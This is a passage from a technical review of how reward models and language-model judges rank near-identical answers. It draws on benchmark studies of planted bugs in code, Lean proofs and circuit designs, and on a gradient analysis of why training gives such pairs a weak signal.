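The Bradley-Terry formula produces a curve of this shape if the chance of a correct ranking is σ(k × gap) for some constant k. With an invented value of 1.5 for k, accuracy would be 59% at a gap of 0.25, 68% at 0.5, 82% at 1 and 90% at 1.5. So the same reward model would score 90% on a benchmark whose pairs are 1.5 points apart and 59% on one whose pairs are 0.25 points apart.

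When two recordings have similar ratings, some of the reward model's apparent errors are errors in the labels. Suppose eight people rate each recording, and their ratings of a recording have a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two average ratings then has a standard error of 0.5. If the true gap is 0.25, the worse recording will get the higher average about 31% of the time, and a reward model that always picked the better recording would be marked wrong on those pairs.

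Low accuracy on close pairs of recordings is also less damaging than low accuracy on code. A listener loses little if a reward model misranks two recordings rated a quarter of a point apart, but code with the wrong rounding function fails its unit tests. The code pairs in RM-Bench have a wide quality gap, yet reward models score near chance on them. This shows that reward models respond only to the differences in quality that they can detect. A large gap in speech quality is usually audible, while a large gap in code quality may depend on how one function rounds 14.5.

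### Pairs on which reward models disagree

A fixed benchmark can miss errors that nobody thought to include. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, let the reward models themselves determine the test pairs. They took 1,000 prompts, rewritten versions of questions from six public benchmarks, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every answer. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers computed for every two reward models A and B, and every pair of answers,

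discrepancy = |margin of A − margin of B|.

For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, the study kept the ten pairs of answers on which the two models differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer was better, and a reward model won the comparison if its ranking matched Claude's and the other model's did not. Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of the 200 pairs checked.

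The ranking differed sharply from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the RewardBench 2 results above, came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. An older and larger model from the same developer, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came first with 91.6%.

These percentages measure how often a reward model agreed with the judge on pairs that it and another reward model ranked in opposite ways. Exactly one of the two models agrees with the judge on each such pair, so, unlike ordinary accuracies, the rates must average about 50% however good the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9%. A model with a rate of 24.9% lost three quarters of these contests, but it may still be right most of the time on ordinary pairs. Some of the disagreements may also be matters of taste. In one of the paper's examples, two answers about a lemming jumping off a cliff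 both correctly reject the myth of mass suicide. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer, and Claude preferred the more comprehensive one.

The method is also unlikely to find small errors, because a discrepancy can be large only if at least one of the two reward models gives the pair a large margin. If one model scored the first cat sentence higher by 0.01 and another scored the second higher by 0.01, they would disagree on the order, but the discrepancy of 0.02 would never reach the top ten. The competition instead finds pairs on which some reward model is confidently wrong.

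Luo and colleagues also used 4,500 such pairs as training data and report that a reward model's RewardBench 2 score rose by 3.1 points, from 56.8% to 59.9%. But the six subset scores in the same table average 58.0% after training, which would make the gain 1.2 points. On individual subsets, the model's score rose by 4.5 points in Maths and fell by 5.4 in Focus.

### Where accuracy is still near chance

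The strongest evidence for near-chance accuracy on objective errors comes from the code domain of RM-Bench with matched styles, which tested reward models from 2024 or earlier. The low scores on close speech pairs are from 2025, but they partly reflect uncertain labels. In RewardBench 2, scores are closest to chance on the precise instruction following subset. Claude Opus 4 and two reward models with averages above 76% each scored 41.9% on it.

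The claim is out of date elsewhere. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct maths answer out of four 89.8% of the time, and in 2026 Nandakishore measured a score of 87.6% on RewardBench 2 for a scalar reward model. Researchers also claim further progress on RM-Bench itself with newer generative systems. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the best results yet on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, using a judge that first identifies how two answers differ and then writes criteria for comparing them.

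A reward model can raise its RM-Bench average by becoming less swayed by style, without getting better at finding bugs. If Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had done as well on the Hard comparisons in chat and maths as it did on the Normal ones, its average would have risen from 70.1% to 77.1%, well above every model in the original results. Its Normal accuracy on code would still have been 56.9%.

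## Single planted errors in code, proofs and agent runs

RM-Bench takes the right and wrong answers in its code pairs from separate runs of GPT-4o, so they differ in structure as well as correctness. A reward model that misranks them may have missed the bug, or it may have responded to some other difference in the code. A cleaner test starts with an answer known to be correct, makes one change that breaks it, and labels both versions with an automatic check, such as unit tests or a proof checker. The two versions then match in style, length and almost every character.

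### Off-by-one edits in contest programs

Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, planted errors in programs from a Japanese programming contest's side track, which allowed AI tools. Nobody outside the organising committee had seen the 13 problems before the contest began, so no judge could have memorised them. The researchers took 134 programs in C++, C and Java that had passed the contest's hidden tests, and changed one place in each copy.

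| Edit | Change | Copies | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower integer | `long long` becomes `int` | 97 | Wrong once a value no longer fits in 32 bits |
| Boundary test | `<=` becomes `<`, or the reverse | 91 | Off by one at the boundary |
| Shorter loop | `i < n` becomes `i < n - 1` | 71 | Skips the last step |
| Flipped sign | `a + b` becomes `a - b` | 89 | Wrong on nearly every input |
| Harmless rewrite | `i++` becomes `++i` in a loop header | 73 | None |
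| Harmless comment | Adds a comment line | 134 | None |

The four harmful edits are listed from hardest to easiest to notice, as the researchers ranked them. The shorter loop makes the same mistake as `sum(range(1, n))`.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the programs as generative judges. Each judge read the problem statement and one program, then estimated the probability that the contest would accept it. No judge saw an original and its altered copy together, so the researchers subtracted one score from the other, much like a reward margin. The problem statement is essential because `<` is a mistake only if the problem calls for `<=`. In an earlier run, the judges received only a problem number, and adding the full statement made every judge better at scoring accepted submissions above rejected ones.

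A judge may lower its score after `<=` becomes `<` without having found the error, because a language model's output can shift when an irrelevant part of the text changes, or even when nothing changes. Participants had resubmitted identical code 17 times, and the judges' probabilities differed between those submissions even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make output repeatable. The harmless edits measure how much scores change when no error has been added. Writing `++i` for `i++` in a loop header alters the text about as much as an off-by-one edit does, but the program computes the same thing. A judge that reacts only to changed text would lower its score equally often after either edit.

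The next table counts a drop in score of more than 0.05 as a reaction. It leaves out programs that the judge scored below 0.5 before any edit, because the judge had already misjudged the original. The last column gives the chance that a planted error lowers the score more than a harmless edit does, so a judge that couldn't tell them apart would get 0.50.

| Judge | Reacted to planted errors | Reacted to harmless edits | Separation |
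|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 113 of 144 (78%) | 11 of 92 (12%) | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 225 of 296 (76%) | 27 of 180 (15%) | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 137 of 200 (69%) | 1 of 129 (1%) | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 of 287 (56%) | 14 of 179 (8%) | 0.75 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are about equal when the comparison includes the harmless edits, because a drop in Claude's score almost always meant a real error. Without those edits, DeepSeek would look clearly better. On the `++i` rewrite alone, DeepSeek's score fell by 0.124 on average, while Claude's rose by 0.001.

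Each such drop means the judge ranked a pair correctly, so its pairwise accuracy on these programs is at least its reaction rate, which ranges from 56% for Gemini to 78% for GPT-5.2. Many of the remaining pairs are probably ties. When Gemini scored the contest's real submissions, it used only ten distinct probabilities and gave more than a third of the programs exactly 1.00. If a program scores 1.00 both before and after an edit, the two versions tie.

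The size of the drop depended on the error. When an edit narrowed an integer type, Gemini's score fell by 0.22 on average and the other judges' scores by 0.40 to 0.45. A flipped sign lowered scores by 0.67 to 0.87. The narrowed type is a near-miss error in the strict sense, since the program compiles and gives right answers until a number grows too large.

### One change in a formal proof

Lean 4 is a language for writing mathematical proofs as code, with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of Lean 4 proofs, one correct and one incorrect, with 50 pairs for each of five kinds of error. The theorems come from a collection of olympiad-level problems.

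To create "minimal variations", the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a correct proof and asked for exactly one change, ideally of one to three characters, that would look plausible but break the proof. In one of the paper's examples, h1 stands for a < b and h2 for b < c. The proof `lt_trans h1 h2` correctly chains them to conclude that a < c, while `lt_trans h2 h1` reverses the order and fails. The researchers used Lean to confirm that each original passed and each altered copy failed, and they filtered out copies with trivial errors such as stray symbols.

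The other incorrect proofs differ more from their partners. Some are failed proofs from theorem-proving models, with comments added by Opus 4.5 to justify the faulty steps. Others are proofs that Opus 4.5 wrote with a typical mistake, or long proofs that don't work. In a final group, the wrong answer is Python code instead of a Lean proof, so those pairs were not checked in Lean. The scores below are order-consistent accuracies, for which random guessing gives 25%.

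| Judge | Minimal variation | Misleading comments | Typical mistake | Long proof | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 52 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 32 | 42 | 42 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26 | 40 | 46 | 36 | 38 |
| Selene-1-70B | 44 | 44 | 18 | 20 | 96 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28 | 34 | 12 | 2 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 16 | 24 | 20 | 10 | 48 |

Selene and CompassJudger are open models that their developers trained to judge answers, and DeepSeek-Prover is a model for writing Lean proofs.

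With 50 pairs per column, a score of 46% on minimal variations has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Opus 4.5, which scored 46%, is therefore above chance, but GPT-5.2, at 26%, could be guessing. The paper numbers minimal variations first among the error types in its main text and second in its appendix, so a reader who goes by number could mistake Opus 4.5's 60% on long proofs for its score on minimal variations. Both tables give 46% for Opus 4.5 and 26% for GPT-5.2 on minimal variations.

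Opus 4.5's lead is hard to interpret because Opus 4.5 also wrote the errors. It might recognise its own edits, or find them more convincing than other models do. A second set of errors from a different model would help settle this.

In Ulusan and colleagues' ranking, 17 of the 26 models scored above the random baseline of 25%, some only barely. They conclude that most models perform at or below a random baseline, which would be true if the baseline were 50%. Averaged over both orders of each pair and all five kinds of error, Opus 4.5 was right 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 64%, against 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was right on 94.9% of pairs when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. It almost always chose the first proof, even though its training had made it good at writing proofs.

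Some low scores have causes other than an inability to see a small difference. GPT-5.2 scored 38% on the pairs with Python code, where several much smaller judges scored 94% or more. It can surely tell Python from Lean, but it may have given credit to Python code that computed the right result, or its verdicts may have been inconsistent because the study left random sampling of answers switched on. Some errors in Lean are also hard to find by reading. One of the suggested edits swaps one automatic proof method for another, and often the only way to tell whether the new method can finish the proof is to run it.

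### Missed bugs and false alarms

A judge that calls everything wrong will catch every error, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. The contest study shows some sign of this problem. GPT-5.2 reacted to the largest share of planted errors, but it had scored 75 of the 134 accepted programs below 0.5 before anyone altered them. The other three judges each scored between 16 and 50 of the unaltered programs below 0.5.

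Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured how often language models miss bugs and how often they reject correct designs in Verilog, a language that describes digital circuits as text. Twelve models each read a specification and one design, and said whether the design was correct or buggy. Every specification has a correct design that passes simulation and a buggy one that fails it, but a model never saw both at once. For 42 circuits, the benchmark has two buggy designs. One contains a real mistake by a language model trying to write the circuit, and the other is a copy of the correct design with a single planted change. In 504 judgments of each kind, the models missed the planted bug 9 times and the real one 28 times. They also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs.

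The planted changes include swapped operators, flipped comparisons and off-by-one numbers. The models missed an off-by-one number once in 36 attempts, although only three circuits had that kind of bug. They had the most trouble with changes that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, missing 6 of 120.

On the main set of 114 circuits, most of which have real bugs, eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct designs. The table shows five of the models. "Both right" means the model judged both the buggy and the correct design of a circuit correctly when it saw them separately. For the last column, the model saw the two designs together, once in each order, and had to pick the correct one both times. Random guessing would score 25% in either column.

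| Model | Bugs missed | Correct designs rejected | Both right | Right pick in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 5.3 | 93.9 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 69.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 40.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 41.2 | 36.0 | 52.6 |

GPT-4.1 missed fewer bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5, but only because it labeled most designs buggy. It picked the correct design more reliably when comparing the two directly, so part of the problem was its threshold for labeling a design buggy, which doesn't affect pairwise accuracy.

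Mahmud also checked whether the models had found the actual bugs. In 94% of correct detections, the explanation described the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but explained the bug correctly in only 41% of them. When models rejected correct designs, it was often because they got a Verilog rule wrong or applied a requirement that wasn't in the specification.

The models normally gave the verdict first and the reason afterwards. When Mahmud asked them to trace the circuit step by step before deciding, the share of correct designs that GPT-4.1 rejected fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Some of its earlier catches had evidently come from a tendency to reject designs whether or not they had bugs. Asking for the same trace after the verdict didn't help, because the models rarely changed an answer they had already given.

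Rewards can also change how readily a model calls a program buggy. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) made one change to each of several short Python functions, kept the altered functions that failed a hidden test, and asked small language models whether they were buggy. A model that answered "buggy" also had to supply an input on which the function fails. In one example, the correct function computes a term of an arithmetic sequence with `a + (n - 1) * d`, and the altered copy has `n - 2`. For a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the correct function returns 9 and the altered one returns 7. A 3-billion-parameter coding model's most likely answer was that the altered function is correct. But three of eight answers sampled from the same model gave an input that exposed the bug, so the model could sometimes find a bug that its most likely answer missed.

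The researchers then trained this model and another small one with reinforcement learning. In one setting, a "buggy" verdict on a buggy program received about three times as much reward on average as the verdict "correct" at the start of training. After 100 steps, the two models identified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

Generative judges are near chance on some kinds of planted error and far above it on others. GPT-5.2 and CompassJudger-14B did about as well as guessing on minimal variations in Lean proofs. On 50 circuits with planted bugs, the twelve hardware reviewers were right on 73% to 99% of designs, against 50% for guessing. The edits are about equally small in both tests, but they require different knowledge to judge, and models have probably seen far less Lean than ordinary program logic. None of these studies lists a conventional scalar reward model among its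 judges. The closest evidence for such models is still their near-chance results on RM-Bench's code pairs, which contain natural errors rather than planted ones.

### Errors in the labels

A machine check can also be wrong or absent. The contest's hidden tests run only on the organisers' system, so Amin and colleagues never ran their altered programs and assumed that every edit meant to cause an error did so. But tightening a boundary test changes nothing if the problem already rules out the excluded value, and this could be true of 35 of the 348 edits labelled harmful. A judge that rightly ignores such an edit appears to have missed an error. When the researchers counted only planted errors inside loops, the separation scores rose from 0.75–0.87 to 0.84–0.95. That restriction also removed the narrowed integers, which were the hardest edits to notice, so the label errors explain only part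 of the rise.

In the hardware study, every design labeled buggy had failed a simulation. Mahmud found that six of them were logically equivalent to the correct design and had failed only because of quirks in how the simulator handles time. All twelve models had called one of these six correct. The six designs accounted for 59 of the models' 118 apparent misses, and the results above exclude them.

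### Near-miss agent runs

An agent run is the record of a language model working through a multi-step task, including its messages, its calls to software tools and the results. For many pairs of runs, no test can settle which is better. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of paired runs that average about 11 turns and reach a maximum of 64. About 70% of the runs are natural, and the rest contain planted faults.

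Fixed rules create some of the faults, for example by dropping one of the user's constraints or changing a figure in a budget. A language model creates others by making a small edit to the agent's text in a highly rated run, leaving the tool calls and replies unchanged. In the edited run, the agent might rely on a constraint that the user has since changed, or respond less thoughtfully to a tool's error message. The edited runs are near-misses in quality as well as wording. An outdated constraint can ruin a plan, but a slightly weaker response to an error message may do little harm.

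A panel of three language models rated each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median. They call a pair hard if the two medians differ by one point and easy if they differ by more. A separate language model then compared the two runs directly, and the researchers dropped the pair if that model disagreed with the ratings. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes any pair whose decisive error the language models missed. Errors that all the models miss can therefore never decide a pair in the benchmark, whereas a test suite would catch such errors in code.

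Two people checked 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86 on safety refusals and 0.71 on complex planning. If each person chose the first and second run about equally often, 0.71 means they disagreed on about one planning pair in seven. The researchers tested scalar reward models, generative reward models and general-purpose language models, and report that accuracy fell sharply on long runs. A small fault is harder to spot in a long run, though people may also find long runs harder to label.

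### Pairs selected for difficulty

Benchmark builders sometimes keep only the items that current judges get wrong. This selection itself lowers scores. Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of being right on each of 1,000 equally difficult pairs and gets about 200 wrong. If those 200 become the "hard" set, the judge scores 0% on it, even though these pairs are no harder than the rest. A second judge with the same ability, whose errors are independent of the first judge's, would still score about 80%.

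The hard version of RTLReviewBench shows a milder form of this effect. Mahmud kept the 22 circuits on which at least six of the twelve models had misjudged one of the two designs. The models' average accuracy was 86% on the full set and 67% on these circuits. GPT-5.4 fell from 83.8% to 50.0%, the accuracy expected from guessing, because it rejected 86.4% of both the buggy and the correct designs, whereas a coin toss would reject about half of each. Some of these circuits are difficult, since errors by half of the models are unlikely to coincide by chance. But Mahmud selected the circuits using the same twelve models' errors, so their scores on this set exaggerate its difficulty. He therefore offers it as a target for future models rather than an unbiased measure of these ones.

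A low score on a set like this shows where judges fail, but it is weak evidence of how often they fail on the answers a policy writes during training, because most of those answers weren't selected for difficulty.

### Planted and natural bugs

The 42 circuits with both kinds of bug give the most direct comparison, because the specification and the correct design stay the same. Models missed 5.6% of the real bugs and 1.8% of the planted ones, and ten of the twelve missed more real bugs than planted ones. Mahmud suggests this is because a planted bug changes one visible token, while a language model's own mistake is part of code generated to look right. Malik and colleagues similarly found that natural factual errors were harder for reward models than induced ones.

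The contest study's results are less clear. When the judges saw only the problem statement and the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an accepted submission above a rejected one 62% of the time and separated planted errors from harmless edits 84% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on real submissions (90%) than on planted errors (85%). The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because 147 of the 359 rejected submissions had exceeded the time limit, a fault that none of the planted errors imitates. The test with planted errors also compares each program with its own original, which cancels out differences between problems. Even so, a judge's rank on one task poorly predicted its rank on the other.

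Planted errors can therefore show whether a judge notices a particular kind of mistake, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many natural errors it will miss. In the hardware study, using only planted bugs would have understated the share of missed bugs by a factor of three. If natural errors are generally harder, a judge that catches nearly every planted error may still miss some of a policy's own mistakes, and a judge that is near chance on planted errors will probably do no better on natural ones.

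## Why training gives near-identical answers a weak signal

Training updates a reward model's parameters using the gradient of the loss. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair's gradient depends on how wrong the model is about the pair and on how far apart the two answers' internal vectors are. Answers that differ only by a `+1` usually have close vectors, so the pair barely changes the parameters even when the model ranks the two answers wrongly.

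### The gradient of one pair

If h is an answer's internal vector and w is the list of weights in the linear output layer, the score is w · h plus a constant, which cancels in the reward margin:

d = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected).

The loss for the pair is −log σ(d). Its derivative with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), and the derivative of d with respect to w is the difference between the two vectors. Multiplying these gives

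gradient = −(1 − σ(d)) × (h_chosen − h_rejected).

The factor 1 − σ(d) is the prediction error, the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. The size of the gradient is this error times the distance between the two answers' representations.

A training step moves w against the gradient, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. The step raises the pair's margin by

η × (1 − σ(d)) × distance².

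The distance appears twice because it determines both the size of the step and how strongly the margin responds to that step. The table shows this effect for two pairs with invented distances. Both margins start at 0, so both prediction errors are 0.5.

| Pair | Distance | Size of gradient | Margin gained in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sum, hello-world answer | 10 | 5 | 50η |
| Correct sum, off-by-one sum | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125η |

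A gradient step on the hello-world pair moves its margin 400 times as far as a step on the near-miss pair moves that pair's margin. A larger prediction error on the near-miss pair would not change this ratio much, because the error cannot exceed 1 and so the gradient cannot exceed 0.5. The hello-world pair's gradient stays above 0.5 until the model prefers the correct answer with 95% probability.

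This derivation covers only the output layer. In the rest of the network, the gradient depends on how differently a small change in the parameters shifts the two vectors. Xie and colleagues assume that this difference is at most a constant times the representation distance. Under that assumption, a small distance guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when the distance is large.

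Their measurements suggest that the two do rise together. Across pairs, the correlation between representation distance and the margin's sensitivity to all the parameters was 0.93 for Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.68 at the start of reward-model training and 0.93 after some training. When the researchers grouped pairs with nearly equal margins, the gradient grew with distance within each group. Reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients of the four categories in the first RewardBench.

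### A correction for distance

Xie and colleagues call this effect representation-distance bias. Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

weight = average distance / distance of this pair,

where the average is a running one over recent batches. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by moving the vectors apart just to shrink the weight.

If the average distance is 5, the hello-world pair gets a weight of 0.5 and the near-miss pair a weight of 10. Both gradients then have size 2.5, but one step still adds 25η to the hello-world pair's margin and only 1.25η to the near-miss pair's. NormBT therefore cuts the ratio between the two margin increases from 400 to 20.

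The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 80,000 pairs from each of two preference collections, once with the ordinary loss and once with NormBT. The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points.

| Base model and training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 |
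| Gemma, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| Llama, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 |

NormBT's gains are concentrated in reasoning, the category with the smallest distances. Among pairs that the two losses led models to rank differently, NormBT's advantage was also clearest at small distances. In one such pair, two Go functions are meant to return the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. The correct one tests each candidate factor j with `isPrime(j)`, but the wrong one uses `isPrime(n)`. Since n isn't prime, that test always fails and the function always returns 1. Only the model trained with NormBT ranked the two functions correctly.

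The size of the gain is uncertain. In a repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 points on average, with a standard error of 2.1. That implies a standard deviation of nearly five points across single runs, so the differences between the table's rows mean little. But all four rows show a gain in reasoning, even though the researchers tuned the learning rate for the ordinary loss and reported that loss's best result.

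Simpler changes also helped in the Gemma and Unified-Feedback setting. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update without reweighting pairs, raised reasoning accuracy from the ordinary loss's 75.4% to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain. Multiplying each pair's loss by the gap between its two quality ratings raised it to 78.1%. Removing the running average from NormBT lowered accuracy to 65.0%, well below that of the ordinary loss. Distances change scale as the network trains, so without the average the weights also drift.

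Xie and colleagues also tested whether the correction improves best-of-N sampling. They drew up to 402 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used a larger reward model to rate the answers each small model picked. NormBT's picks scored higher. But the larger model may miss small errors too, so the higher scores don't show that the picks contained fewer of them.

On RM-Bench, accuracy with matched styles rose from 59.5% to 60.7%, but accuracy on code went from 50.19% to 50.05%, so correcting the bias did not help with the code pairs on which reward models do worst. This may be because the two programs in an RM-Bench pair come from separate attempts, while the two Go functions differ in a single place. A small base model may also have learned too little about code for any weighting to help.

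NormBT can also amplify noise. Xie and colleagues point out that two answers' vectors may be close because a decisive difference is hard to represent, or because the answers hardly differ. Suppose a training pair contains `range(1, n+1)` and `range(1, n + 1)`, which differ only in spacing, and a labeller picked one at random. The pair would get a weight of 100 at a distance of 0.05, and its gradient would be as large as that of the off-by-one pair. The researchers' data excluded pairs with identical ratings, which removes many such cases, but they warn that noisier data may need extra handling.

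### Whether close pairs catch up

One objection to the argument from distance is that the prediction error changes during training. As the model learns the hello-world pair, its error on that pair shrinks, and so does the gradient. At a margin of 4, the error is 0.018 and the gradient is 0.18, below the near-miss pair's 0.25. With enough training, the near-miss pair should therefore catch up.

The near-miss pair can catch up in principle, but it takes a long time. If the network's vectors stay fixed and the two pairs don't affect each other, the near-miss pair needs about 400 times as many steps as the hello-world pair to reach any given margin. With a learning rate of 0.01, the hello-world pair reaches a margin of 4 in fewer than 60 steps and the near-miss pair in about 23,000. When the hello-world pair reaches that margin, the near-miss margin is only about 0.07, which is a 52% preference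 for the correct sum.

In practice the pairs affect each other, because they share weights. If the two difference vectors point in slightly opposed directions, with a cosine of −0.1, the first step on the hello-world pair lowers the near-miss margin by 0.25η, while a step on the near-miss pair raises it by only 0.125η. With a cosine of +0.1, the same hello-world step would raise the near-miss margin by 0.25η, so training on easy pairs can also help with hard ones. Close pairs can help each other too. If every off-by-one error shifted the vector in the same direction, the small gradients from thousands of such pairs would add up.

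#### Few passes through the data

Xie and colleagues trained each model for one epoch, or one pass through the data. With 80,000 pairs and 256 pairs in each update, that is about 310 updates, and each pair contributes to only one. A near-miss pair would make up a larger share of the gradient once the model had learned the easy pairs, but a pair used before then isn't used again. The learning rate also shrank towards the end of the run, when the easy pairs' gradients had faded.

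More epochs would give close pairs more updates but would also risk overfitting. A large network can lower the loss on a near-miss pair by memorising it, without learning where `range` stops. It can also memorise pairs with wrong labels. Training accuracy would then rise while accuracy on new answers did not. Longer training therefore solves the problem only if the network learns something that also applies to other off-by-one errors.

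#### Optimisers that rescale gradients

The step-by-step calculation assumes plain gradient descent, and Xie and colleagues used a close variant, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Language model developers more often use Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. A parameter with consistently small gradients can therefore move as fast as one with large gradients.

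How much Adam helps a close pair depends on which parameters the pair shares with easy pairs. Suppose the two vectors in the hello-world pair differ only in their first number, by 10, and the two in the near-miss pair differ only in their second, by 0.5. Adam's first step changes both weights by about η, so the margins rise by 10η and 0.5η. The ratio is 20 instead of 400, the same as under NormBT.

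If both pairs differ in the same number, Adam doesn't change their relative influence, because training averages the gradients of all pairs in a batch before Adam rescales them. The near-miss pair still contributes a twentieth as much as the hello-world pair. If their gradients have opposite signs, the hello-world pair determines which way the weight moves. Adam does speed up later training, because it keeps the steps from shrinking as fast as the easy pairs' gradients. NormBT's reported gains come from stochastic gradient descent, so they may overstate how much it would help when training with Adam.

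### Why a steep score function generalises poorly

Even with unlimited training, the reward model would have to give very different scores to two vectors that are close together. A score margin of 4 requires a slope of at least 0.4 if the vectors are 10 apart, and at least 8 if they are 0.5 apart.

A function that steep also amplifies differences that don't matter. Suppose w has length 8 and points along the difference between the correct sum and the off-by-one sum. Any other edit that moves the vector by 0.5 in that direction will also change the score by 4, even if it only renames a variable. The reward model could fit its training pair perfectly and still score a wrong program above a correct one because of a variable name.

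The network can avoid a steep output layer by learning vectors that place the two sums farther apart. It must then respond strongly to a two-character edit while ignoring other edits of the same size. It can do this if it has learned what `+1` does in this position. If it has only learned to react to small changes in general, an earlier layer will be steep instead and cause the same errors.

Statistical theory supports part of this argument. Sun and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on fixed vectors approaches the true preference probabilities as the number of pairs n grows. The proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the vector. If β measures smoothness (roughly, how many times the function can be differentiated) and each vector contains m numbers, the bound on the error shrinks approximately in proportion to

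n^(−β / (β + m)),

in the case where the theorem assumes least about the preference probabilities. With m = 10 and β = 2, halving the bound takes 64 times as many pairs. With β = 1, it takes about 2,000 times as many.

A steep function can still be smooth in this sense, though its steepness presumably enlarges the constant in front of the bound. The bound is also of little use for real reward models, whose vectors contain thousands of numbers. With m = 2,000 and β = 2, halving the bound would take 2^1001 times as many pairs. The theorem supports the claim that rougher functions need more data, but a developer can't use it to work out how many near-miss pairs to collect.

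In the same paper, Sun and colleagues recommend estimating the size of a reward gap by comparing answers that are relatively close in reward. Near a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the predicted probability changes the estimated margin by 0.04, compared with about 0.57 at a margin of 4. The recommendation concerns answers that are close in quality, so it doesn't apply to the off-by-one pair, whose answers are far apart in quality.

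### Correctness signals inside language models

Reweighting can't help if the network's vectors contain no information about the error. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in four open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran correct and incorrect programs through each model, averaged the internal vectors of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and they scored each new program by how far its vector extends along it.

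This method is closely related to a scalar reward model, whose output layer also scores an answer by projecting its vector onto a direction. If the output weights start at zero and the vectors stay fixed, every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a prediction error of 0.5, so the first full-batch step of Bradley-Terry training moves the weights exactly along the average difference between chosen and rejected vectors. The study therefore tests roughly what a reward model could extract from a language model's vectors before training changes them.

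To isolate the error, the researchers took correct Python programs from two benchmarks, HumanEval and BigCodeBench, and made altered versions, each with a single edit. They used 20 kinds of edit, including changing `a` to `a + 1`, replacing 5 with 6, and deleting a statement. They kept only the edited programs that failed the benchmark's tests, 4,566 for HumanEval and 27,928 for BigCodeBench. They then tested each direction on tasks they had not used to construct it.

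| Programs used to find the direction | Test | Guessing | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs and edited copies | Correct program or edited copy | 50 | 83.3 | 71.6 |
| Correct programs and edited copies | Correct program among four attempts | 25 | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Correct programs and failed attempts | Correct program among four attempts | 25 | 56.7 | 52.8 |

The first row shows that the vectors contain information about small errors, and that this information points in a similar direction across tasks. The gradients of many close pairs could therefore reinforce each other, making it more plausible that these pairs catch up. But these figures combine all 20 kinds of edit. Statement deletions make up about 31% of the BigCodeBench edits, and a missing statement may be easier to detect than a shifted boundary. Accuracy was lower on HumanEval, where the most common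 edit was a changed constant, though Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of edited programs may explain this.

The second row shows that separating a program from its damaged copy is different from judging programs written independently. On BigCodeBench, the direction learned from edited copies did worse than guessing, partly because of the choice of layer. When the researchers chose the layer using the benchmark's own attempts, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below the 56.7% they reached by learning from failed attempts. Adding edited programs that another language model had rewritten without changing the fault barely changed the results, so the direction doesn't seem to depend on surface details such as variable names. A similar limit could explain why NormBT improved reasoning on RewardBench but not code on RM-Bench, though neither study tests that explanation.

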